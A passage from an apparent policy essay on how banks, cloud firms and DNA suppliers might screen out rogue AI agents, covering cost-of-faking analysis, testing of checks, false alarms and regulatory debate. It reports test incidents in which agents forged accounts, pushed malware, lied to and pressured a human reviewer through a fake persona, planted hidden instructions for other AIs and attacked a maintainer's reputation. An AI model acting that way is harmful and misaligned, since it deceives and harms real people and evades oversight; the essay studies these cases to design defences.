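If an account costs the agent $50 and is worth $2 a day to it, the company has to close the account within 25 days. The company could also raise the price to $100 by requiring two people to vouch for each account. The agent would then have to pay $100 for an account worth $60, but a lawful customer who works alone would also have to find a second person. Hardt and colleagues look for the rule that makes the fewest errors after applicants have made every change that is worth it to them.

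The result changes if the agent earns more. An agent that makes $100 a day from fraud gains $66 after expenses and recovers Maria's fee on the first day. An agent whose only machine is about to go offline might pay anything up to its full $300 in savings, because money is no use to it once it stops running. To deter that agent, faking has to cost more than it has saved.

Anticipating applicants' behaviour can recover most of the accuracy a rule loses when applicants adapt to it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated an experiment by Hardt and colleagues in which half the cases belonged to each class, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. An ordinary classifier was right 81% of the time until applicants adapted, and about 54% afterwards. A classifier that correctly anticipated their changes was right about 80% of the time. A gatekeeper would have to estimate how much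 effort or money faking takes, but Hardt and colleagues found that a rough estimate was enough to beat an ordinary classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network.

Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping the rule secret a robust defence, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions. An agent that can apply hundreds of times has many decisions to infer it from. Secrecy can delay this, but a rule that tests for something hard to acquire still works once it is public.

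### Ranking real checks by the cost of faking

Some checks fail at random, and the average cost of getting past one is the cost of an attempt divided by the fraction of attempts that succeed. Suppose a forged licence costs $5. With document software that accepts 13.8% of forgeries, each success would cost the agent about $36, which is less than the $60 the account is worth. With the product that accepts 0.88%, each success would cost about $568. Better software can therefore make forgery unprofitable, as well as letting fewer forgeries through. This assumes that the agent needs a new forgery for each attempt, which is more likely when companies share their refusals.

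The next table ranks checks roughly from the hardest to fake to the easiest, again for an account worth $60.

| What the check tests | What an agent without it must do | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of a cryptographic key | Get the key's owner to lend it, or steal it | Yes, while the owner keeps control of it |
| The DNA sequence in an order | Change the sequence and risk destroying its function | Mostly, for known sequences |
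| A deposit that the company keeps if it closes the account for abuse | Put up money it expects to lose | Yes, if the deposit is above $60 |
| A genuine document and a live face | Pay an accomplice $50 | Only if accounts close within 25 days |
| A document alone | Spend $36 to $568 on forgeries | Depends on the software |
| An order below a size threshold | Order little, as a small agent would anyway | No |
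| A name that is on no sanctions list | Nothing | No |
| A typed statement of purpose | Write a sentence | No |

Checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences is like checking spam for links, because the dangerous part of the order is the part the buyer wants. Design tools weaken this check by finding sequences that look different but may work the same way. The deposit works for a different reason, which is that it costs a rogue customer more than a lawful one, who gets the money back. Some lawful customers can't afford the deposit, though.

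A person who signs a false statement of purpose may be committing an offence, and an investigator can later compare the statement with what the customer did. But the statement does nothing to stop an agent from getting the resource. The company-formation firms in *Global Shell Games* that offered their services without requiring documents relied on little more than such a statement.

Classifiers trained on examples need especially close maintenance because attackers can automate the search for their mistakes. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that worked even against the best-defended AI systems.

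### A gatekeeper with no goals of its own

A fixed check is easier to test than an AI agent that a company could use to investigate applicants instead, because the check gives the same answer to the same request. Testers can run a thousand forgeries through it and publish the share it accepts, and that share will be the same tomorrow, at least for the same forgeries. An auditor can read the rule and the log of its decisions, and a customer it wrongly refuses can find out which condition he failed.

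Nobody can flatter, threaten or bribe a signature check, and it can't collude with the software it is meant to stop. Collusion between agents is a realistic concern. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes cyber tests in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task. It also left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. A defending agent could receive such an offer, and somebody would have to oversee that agent too.

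A language model that screens applications has only part of this protection because, even if it has no goals, it reads text that the applicant wrote. In the same tests, an agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. A screening model can be safer if it reads only fixed fields, such as a company number or a DNA sequence, and can return only "accept", "hold" or "refuse".

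A serious objection to fixed checks is that a rule that handles one request at a time can miss a plan whose individual steps look ordinary. In the most serious run of those tests, the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a software project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Thousands of developers open accounts, propose changes and answer comments every day. A check can consult records of earlier requests, but only if somebody has decided in advance which requests belong together.

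An agent could also break into a gatekeeper's computer, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's networks, and make the check approve anything. A company can reduce this risk by running checks on separate machines that customers' software can't reach. Fixed checks also don't follow up on refusals, as an investigator would.

### A predictor at the counter

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a far more capable check that would still have no goals. Their "Scientist AI" would make predictions and answer questions without acting on the world. As a guardrail, it would examine every action that an AI agent proposed and apply a threshold:

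block if P(harm | action, circumstances) > threshold

The guardrail would block or replace a risky action. Before deployment, the same system could also test the agent's behaviour in training and suggest safer versions. In principle, such a predictor could stop an action nobody had thought to list, which an ordinary rule can't do.

The design suits a company that can pass every action of its own agent through the guardrail. A rogue agent has escaped any such arrangement or never had one, so a bank or cloud company would have to run the predictor itself on requests from strangers. Renting a server is harmless in itself, so the predictor would have to predict what the customer will do next. For that it would need information on who controls the account, what will run on the machine, where the money came from and which other companies have refused the customer. A cloud company usually can't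 see its customers' code, and a bank can see a payment to a cloud company but not what the server is for.

A better predictor can't make up for missing information. Suppose rogue agents open 10 of every 100,000 new cloud accounts and use each one to rent a small machine that runs a language model day and night. Suppose 5,000 lawful customers do the same. A perfect predictor that had only this information would correctly give each of these accounts a 10 in 5,010, or 0.2%, chance of being rogue, but the company still wouldn't know which 10 to close.

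The proposal fits DNA screening better, because the supplier has the whole sequence. A predictor that could estimate what an unfamiliar protein does might catch dangerous designs that don't resemble anything on a list. Some other check would still have to assess the customer's intentions.

Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to learn whether their guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals or behaviour. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require constraints on the design of the agent itself. A gatekeeper can't impose those constraints on someone else's agent.

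Recent tests show how an agent's reasoning might mislead a system that monitors it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI tests with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A predictor that trusted this reasoning would underestimate the harm. But the model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It could therefore recognise a harm when questioned and still go ahead as an agent. This gives some support to Bengio and colleagues' idea of separating prediction from action, although the experiment didn't test their guardrail.

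A threshold for single actions can also miss the risk of a whole plan. If the threshold is a 1% risk of harm and a plan has 100 steps that each carry an independent 0.5% risk, every step passes, but the plan has a 39% chance of causing harm. The predictor could assess the whole plan if the steps were identified as belonging together. If a rogue agent spread its requests over several companies under several names, somebody would first have to link them.

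### The code that two false developers defended

A person might not do better than a rule. In the same AISI tests, for example, a person had to decide whether to accept an agent's code while the agent argued with him.

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each agent to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions had mistakenly told the model that the intended route was off limits. This error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs with usable instructions.

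In the worst run, the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through myNetwork, a real open-source program for scanning networks, and proposed a change containing malicious code. The automatic sign-up checks on GitHub, which hosts myNetwork, had not stopped the agent from opening accounts under false identities. The remaining barrier was the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

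Sinan Can Demir, an outsider to the project and a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, noticed the problem first and posted a public warning that the change contained malware. The agent replied that he was mistaken. It then used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to say that the code was clean and press the maintainer to accept it. Demir had thought the agent was a human hacker. In a Reuters interview that appears in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, he said the replies made him "second-guess" himself.

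He found that the code was malicious by running it in an isolated environment and using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer rejected the code.

Demir's judgement mattered because he became suspicious and chose a good test, but the test needed little judgement. It also moved the dispute to something harder to fake. The agent could invent another engineer in minutes, but it couldn't remove the malicious part of the code without giving up the attack. A project could make such a test routine by running every proposed change in isolation before anyone reads the comments, though malicious behaviour may not appear on every run.

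The case is weak evidence that people make reliable gatekeepers. AISI says that in several cases the margin was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance. Luck also played a part. Demir was looking for projects because more than 20 employers had turned him down for internships. And one correct refusal is little evidence of how often reviewers miss malicious changes, because reviewers who missed half of them would still get a result like this half the time.

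A person who refuses an agent can also face retaliation. Anthropic (2026) describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A fixed check has no reputation for an agent to attack, but the people who run it do.

The Mythos agent continued despite the maintainer's refusals until its allotted time ran out, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Anthropic later replayed the episode from various points. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers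 inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. The experiment tested warnings, and an agent may respond differently to a refusal, but the results are still a reason to put checks early, where an agent opens its first account.

On 28 July, three days after the agent's unsanctioned activity began, AISI's automatic security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They couldn't tell from the alert what the agent was doing, but they might not have checked the records without the alert.

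In response, AISI is adding more fixed barriers, including tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope as they happen. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### Which tasks need an investigator

| | Rule that nobody revises | Rule that people maintain | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
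| What it can respond to | Only what its authors foresaw | What people have learned since the last version | New facts in the case at hand |
| Time per request | Seconds | Seconds | Hours to years |
| How it fails | One successful fake keeps working | A fake works until the next revision | She is deceived, pressured or too busy |
| Where it fits | Signatures, spending caps, expiry dates | Forged documents, sequence lists, lists of risky banks | Linked requests, accomplices, unclear purposes |

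Software can make a decision without human judgement when it needs only the request and the company's own records. It can check whether a signature is valid, an access key has expired, a purchase exceeds its mandate, or an unverified customer already rents the one machine the rules allow. Nothing the customer argues changes these facts, so letting a person make exceptions would mostly add a way to get past the check. Limits on new accounts are especially useful because they work even when no one knows which customers are rogue.

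Rules for catching forged documents and redesigned proteins need maintenance. People have to collect the failures, revise the software and test it again, but they don't have to review each request. Making test purchases to keep a list of spam sellers' banks current would be this kind of maintenance.

A person has to investigate when the request doesn't contain the information needed to decide. Somebody had to compare the firewall's alerts with the training records to discover that ROME was mining cryptocurrency. People also have to decide whether an address belongs on a stablecoin issuer's block list, or whether a biologist's explanation for a flagged order makes sense. Maria's account looks like any other until somebody asks why six unconnected people have opened accounts that all pay from the same wallet.

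There would never be enough investigators to replace the fixed checks. If each case took half an hour, the agents from the last section that submitted 500 applications a day would occupy more than 30 people. If fixed checks refused 99% of the applications and held the rest, one person could review the remaining five in two and a half hours.

What she learns can then become a rule. After the myNetwork case, for example, a platform could stop accounts less than a month old from vouching for other people's code. An agent could still invent an engineer in minutes, but it would have to pay its running costs for a month before the fake account could vouch for any code, and honest newcomers would have to wait just as long.

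## Testing the checks and counting their cost to lawful users

To improve a check, people need to know what it misses, but a company's own records don't show that. The records list the customers it refused, but a rogue agent it accepted looks like any other customer who pays on time. British financial firms have this problem with sanctions lists. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a review by their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 95% of the firms that screened their customers had found no true match since 2022. Perhaps almost no sanctioned people applied, or the software may have missed them. To find out, somebody has to submit cases whose right answer is already known.

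### Finding out what a check misses

The FCA ran such cases through firms' screening systems. A-Team Insight reports that the systems identified the sanctioned party in 90% of cases when the name was exact and in 75% when it had a minor change, such as a different spelling. Matching a name against a list is one of the simplest checks, yet it missed 10% to 25% of these cases. Some firms had to ask their software vendor why a name had raised no alert.

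The result matters for lists of refused customers, even though a rogue agent's name isn't on any sanctions list. In the earlier example of 50 companies sharing a list of refused customers, an agent with 20 false identities had a 69% chance of getting in if the list missed a returning identity 10% of the time. The agent's chance would rise to 93% if the list missed one 25% of the time.

Seeded cases test the software but not how staff respond to an alert. An authorised test purchase tests the whole process, from application to delivery. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran a similar test on the federal marketplace for subsidised health insurance. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants in October 2024. Of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025 coverage, 18 were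 still insured that September. The marketplace asked some of the 2024 applicants for documents, but they got insurance even though GAO sent none. A laboratory test of document software would not have revealed this, because there was no document to examine.

GAO's testers tried to act like ordinary consumers, for example by phoning when the website told them to, so a determined forger might do better. GAO also warns that its results can't be generalised to everyone who enrols.

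Small tests are also a poor measure of a check that rarely fails. If a check refuses all of 100 test requests, its true leak rate could still be as high as 3%, because the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Fifty cloud companies would each need a leak rate of about 0.2% to keep an agent's chance of getting a server from any of them to 10%. Showing that one company met that rate would take about 1,500 test applications, all of them refused.

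| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised test purchase | How often the whole process serves a customer it should refuse | Tactics the testers didn't try |
| Seeded cases | How often the software flags a known bad case | Staff decisions, and kinds of case nobody thought to include |
| Review of refusals | How many refused customers were lawful | People who gave up before a decision |
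| Time from alert to suspension | How long a customer keeps the resource after somebody could have acted | Customers who never trigger an alert |
| Repeat test after a change | Whether a repair worked and whether it broke anything else | What attackers do next |

Response times are easy to measure, but firms can start counting from different points. The FCA found that in 2025 firms took an average of 116 days to report a possible sanctions breach after identifying it. They may have frozen the account much sooner, and the average leaves out the time before they identified the breach. For comparison, an agent with $300 that spends $34 a day would run out of money within nine days.

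The checks need retesting after every revision, because a new list or matching rule can break something that used to work. Baker McKenzie's *UK Financial Conduct Authority publishes report* quotes the FCA's praise for firms that retest after such changes and trace the cause of each mismatch. About two-thirds of the firms the FCA examined said they applied list updates within a day, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026), but some vendor-supplied lists had errors or omissions.

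Testing achieves little if nobody acts on the results. GAO had already sent 15 fictitious applications to marketplaces for the enrolment period that ended in January 2016, and it describes its latest results as generally consistent with that earlier work. The agency in charge had not updated its assessment of fraud risks since 2018. Starling, a British online bank, repaired its sanctions screening and reviewed past payments after the FCA found serious gaps. Outside testers confirmed that the repaired system worked, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*, and the review found a number of potential breaches. Such a review is necessary because repairing a sign-up check does nothing about customers who already have accounts.

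A company that knows the test cases can tune its software to them. The FCA has built a set of artificial bank records with money laundering planted in them. Firms can use these records if they join an FCA data exercise, according to *Research Note* by Gosland, Mueller and colleagues. A-Team Insight reports the FCA's warning that a firm could get better at spotting the planted patterns without getting better at spotting real ones. Testers can reduce this problem by withholding some test cases from firms.

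Who may run these tests depends on the industry. Financial regulators can test the firms they supervise, and firms can hire outsiders. Vendors of identity software submit it to government laboratories for testing. The FBI approved the DNA test purchases, and the new American policy would require NIST to do such testing regularly. Cloud companies can test themselves, but the proposed American rule that would have introduced audits remains unfinished. A researcher who opened cloud accounts under invented names without permission would risk breaking the company's terms and possibly the law. That is partly why there are still only guesses about the leak rate for small chip rentals, which may be the most important number for a rogue agent.

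### A thousand lawful customers for each rogue one

Even an accurate check can flag far more lawful customers than rogue ones. Take a cloud company with 10 million customers, 100 of them rogue agents. Its software flags 99% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. That makes 99 rogue accounts and 99,999 lawful ones, or about 1,000 lawful customers for each rogue one:

lawful customers flagged per rogue one = (false alarm rate × lawful customers) / (detection rate × rogue customers)

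Catching more rogue accounts would barely change this ratio. If the software caught all 100, the ratio would still be about 1,000. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about 100.

The company can also run a second check on the accounts that the software flagged.

| What the company does with flagged accounts | Rogue accounts refused | Lawful customers refused | Lawful refused per rogue |
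|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses them all | 99 | 99,999 | 1,010 |
| Runs another check that uses the same signals | 99 | 99,999 | 1,010 |
| Runs an independent check with the same error rates | 98 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Asks for an identity document and uses good software | 98 | 3,150 | 32 |
| Limits them to one chip each | 0 | 0 | none |

The document row is based on the best results from the Homeland Security tests and on the assumption that every rogue agent presents a forgery. An agent that had paid an accomplice like Maria would pass. The row also leaves out lawful customers who have no document to show or who don't bother to reply.

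Checking in stages also saves staff time. Spending half an hour on each of the 100,098 accounts that the software flagged would take about 25 people a year. If an independent second check narrowed the list first, one person could review the remaining accounts in about 14 weeks.

Limiting how much each flagged account can rent avoids refusing anyone. Without a limit, 100 rogue accounts renting eight chips each would hold 800. With a limit of one chip per flagged account, they would hold 107, because the one account the software missed would still have eight. Nearly 100,000 lawful customers would be under the same limit, but they would notice only if they wanted a second chip. If one in 50 did, about 2,000 people would have to prove who they are. Such a limit works for computing power but not for DNA, because a laboratory can copy DNA.

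### What lawful users pay

If a bank earns $50 a year from an account and spends $80 investigating one alert on it, the bank has a reason to close the account even if the customer did nothing wrong. Banks call it de-risking when they drop whole groups of customers for reasons like this. Charities that work in war zones and migrants who send money home are typical examples, because their ordinary payments resemble the ones the software looks for. Counts of sanctions breaches and seized money don't include these customers, so a regulator that watches only those numbers won't see that they lost their accounts.

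The health insurance marketplace chose to accept more fraud rather than turn away lawful applicants. GAO found that nearly 68,000 Social Security numbers were each used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised insurance in 2024. A rule of one enrolment per number would have prevented this. Officials told GAO that they allow several because a number may already be in use, through theft or a typing error, when its real owner applies. The stricter rule would deny that owner insurance.

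Identity checks also create stores of documents that are worth stealing. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customer records. Geudens's *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, a newsletter article hostile to such laws, lists images of government identity documents, partial Social Security numbers and account balances among the stolen data. Coinbase put the number affected at under 1% of its monthly users. Customers can't change a face or a date of birth after a theft, as they could a password. Closing an account doesn't remove the risk either, because European and American rules require banks to keep identifying information for five years after a customer leaves.

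Documents stolen from one company can also weaken another company's check, because forgers can make better forgeries when they have real documents to copy. A supplier could avoid adding to the documents available to steal by recording that a customer passed the check and, where the law allows, deleting the images.

Checks cost small suppliers a larger share of their revenue. According to Lawfare, the American proposal on cloud customers would have covered resellers as well as the companies that own the machines. If running a compliant check costs at least $100,000 a year, that minimum is 10% of the annual revenue of a reseller that sells $1 million of computing, and 0.001% for a company that sells $10 billion. Exempting small firms would spare them the expense, but a rogue agent needs only one lax seller. Shared checking services may be a better answer, although a mistake by one service would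 affect every company that uses it.

### The Cato Institute's case against broad checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argued in 2026 against extending know-your-customer rules across the AI industry. It mainly opposes a rule that would make AI developers monitor customers who do cybersecurity work, but most of its arguments apply more widely.

The strongest of them is that a request may not reveal whether the customer is a criminal. Two people might each ask a model to map the exposed services on a network, one to test a rural hospital's defences and the other to help a ransomware gang. Their requests are identical, so the developer has to ask about the customers, and the honest one tells the truth while the criminal lies. Cato concludes that such a check would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". If the law punished developers for missing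 a dangerous customer, they would also flag every borderline case and overwhelm the authorities with reports.

Cato says bank reporting rules show where such checks lead. By its count, the American rules cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports, which led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one for every 100,000 reports. Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to cut reports of cash transactions by at least 30%, complained again in 2001 that the volume was hindering law enforcement, and ordered another review in 2020. Cato regards all three efforts as failures. The figure of 275 understates the rules' benefit because it omits investigations by other agencies and doesn't count criminals who stayed away from banks, but the benefit would have to be far larger than that figure suggests for the system to look efficient.

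Cato also worries about the logs themselves. A developer's records of its customers' security work would show attackers which companies had weaknesses and where. Cato predicts that researchers and journalists who knew the government might read their questions would stop asking, or would move to foreign models and models they can run themselves, but it has no measurement of how many would leave.

Cato would rather see tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger computer security tried first. That order is reasonable against human criminals, but a rogue agent can't go to prison. Penalties would work only on its accomplices, and of the three measures only better security acts on the agent itself. Cato accepts identity checks in narrow cases, such as when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable system.

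Supporters of cloud checks reply that they want much less than Cato fears. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, written by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security for Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a cloud company would verify its customers' identities and report them to the government, without showing the government what those customers run. Large providers already collect some of this information. As an example of what happens without such checks, the article cites Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Reuters journalists found this in Chinese procurement documents. The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House of Representatives by spring 2026 and was before the Senate.

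This answers the objection about private content but not the one about stored identity documents. The two sides also disagree about the comparison with banking. The fellow says customer checks at banks don't amount to surveillance of people's finances, while Cato points out that a bank must report the name, address and account number behind every cash transaction above $10,000.

Other proposals are meant to limit how much information is collected. Goemans and colleagues describe monitoring that would keep and inspect particular logs only after a highly accurate classifier had found signs of misuse, but they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. They also cite a finding that customer checks at cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. For AI tools used in biology, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist* that universities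 and other research institutions vouch for their own scientists. The tool's provider would screen outputs and watch for use that didn't fit the declared research. The scheme would need no new law and would give scientists at known institutions easy access, but people who work alone would have nobody to vouch for them.

Egan and Heim avoid most of Cato's objections by limiting their scheme to very large amounts of computing, which affects few customers. A check meant to stop small rogue agents has to cover small rentals too, so Cato's objections about cost, stored data and small firms apply to it in full. The best compromise may be to let unverified customers rent a small amount of computing and to ask for identity only when they want more. Most customers would then not have to identify themselves, but some small rogue agents could still run.

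### Should sellers refuse every agent that supports itself?

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that a rule refusing all self-sovereign agents, which have no human sponsor, would make matters worse. He thinks agents that couldn't do lawful work would turn to crime, much as the American war on drugs made the drug trade more harmful. He would blacklist only the agents that committed crimes.

Ball's argument depends on agents having something to lose. The agent that earns $36 a day and spends $34 makes a profit of $730 a year from honest work. If it could make $66 a day after expenses from fraud, it would pass $730 on the twelfth day. Blacklisting would deter it only if somebody usually caught it before then, or took back what it had made. Under a total ban, the agent would have no honest income to lose, so the threat of a blacklist would not deter it. Ball is right that permission to work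 gives agents an incentive to stay honest, but the incentive is weak while honest work pays so little. The OpenLife agents earned almost nothing, and many iLands agents began sending strangers unwanted email.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. An agent that can't rent a computer stops running, whether its money came from freelance work or fraud, whereas a person who can't find lawful work still has to eat. A ban that every seller of computing enforced would therefore work against criminal agents too. But no such ban is expected, and Ball's case is strongest against a partial one, because the agents that got past it would tend to be those most willing to lie about what they were.

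A self-sovereign agent is a risky customer even with a good record, because it can revise its own code and tactics, and nobody can readily stop it if it changes. Ball seems to accept part of this, since he wants such agents to face considerable friction when they act in the physical world. For instance, he would bar them by default from buying houses, or from operating a bulldozer without a responsible person behind them.

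One reader of his essay rejected his claim that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, and thought it outrageous for people who build powerful AI to talk as if only others could make them stop. Another pointed out that an identity system can show who is accountable for a decision without showing that the decision was right. Similarly, a seller could identify an agent perfectly and still not know whether to serve it.

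Most agents act on somebody's behalf, so an even simpler policy of refusing all software won't work. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs to keep programs out, assuming that a program filling in a form was probably sending spam. That assumption no longer holds, because customers now send agents to shop for them.

Suppose 5% of the cloud company's 10 million customers, or 500,000, use agents to manage their accounts, and the 100 rogue agents are among them. A perfect detector of automation would flag all 100, along with 499,900 lawful accounts, or about 5,000 for each rogue one. That is five times as many as the imperfect software flagged in the earlier example. Flagging automation would also push lawful agents to pass as human, making them harder to tell from rogue ones. A seller learns more by asking who is responsible for the agent and what that person has allowed it to do.

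### Who bears the loss

Whether a company runs a good check depends largely on who bears the loss when the check fails. In GAO's test, insurers were receiving more than $10,000 a month in government subsidies for 18 people who didn't exist, and taxpayers bore the loss. A cloud company that rents a server to a rogue agent is in a similar position, because it collects the rent while other people suffer the harm.

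A company that looks only at its own profits will run a check when

share of applicants who are rogue × share the check stops × company's loss per rogue customer > cost of the check per applicant

Suppose one applicant in 100,000 is rogue, and a company's check costs $2 per applicant and stops 99% of the rogue ones. The check also turns away 1% of lawful applicants, who would each have brought in $100 of profit, so it loses the company about another $1 per applicant. The company gains from the check only if each rogue customer would cost it more than about $300,000. A small agent that pays its bills costs the company far less than that, so without outside pressure the company has no financial reason to look for it.

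Making the company liable for the harm would raise its loss, but victims would have to trace the harm to a particular server, and a small reseller might go bankrupt before paying. Liability would also encourage the company to refuse every doubtful customer, since nobody fines it for turning away a lawful one. A regulator could counter this by publishing false alarm rates alongside leak rates and giving refused customers a quick appeal.

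Financial regulators can penalise weak controls without having to show what harm followed. The Payments Association's *FinCrime Dynamics newsletter* reports fines of nearly £29 million for Starling and £21 million for Monzo, both online banks. Monzo's customer numbers had grown almost tenfold in four years while its controls lagged. The FCA counted Starling's repairs in its favour. A cloud company that expected fines on this scale would have a reason to check its customers even if no rogue agent had rented from it.

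A safe harbour instead protects a company from liability if it has met a set standard. Small firms would know what to do, and companies would have less reason to turn away doubtful customers. But if the standard only required a company to own certain software, the company could buy it, ignore the alerts and keep its protection. Tying the protection to a recent test by outsiders would avoid this, because a company whose check had stopped working would lose its protection.

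Purchasing rules steer business to suppliers with good checks. The new American policy on DNA restricts which suppliers federally funded researchers may use, and governments could similarly buy computing only from cloud companies that pass test applications. The largest providers would probably comply, because governments are valuable customers. But a small agent could still rent from a marketplace that rents out idle graphics cards to hobbyists and has no government contracts to lose.
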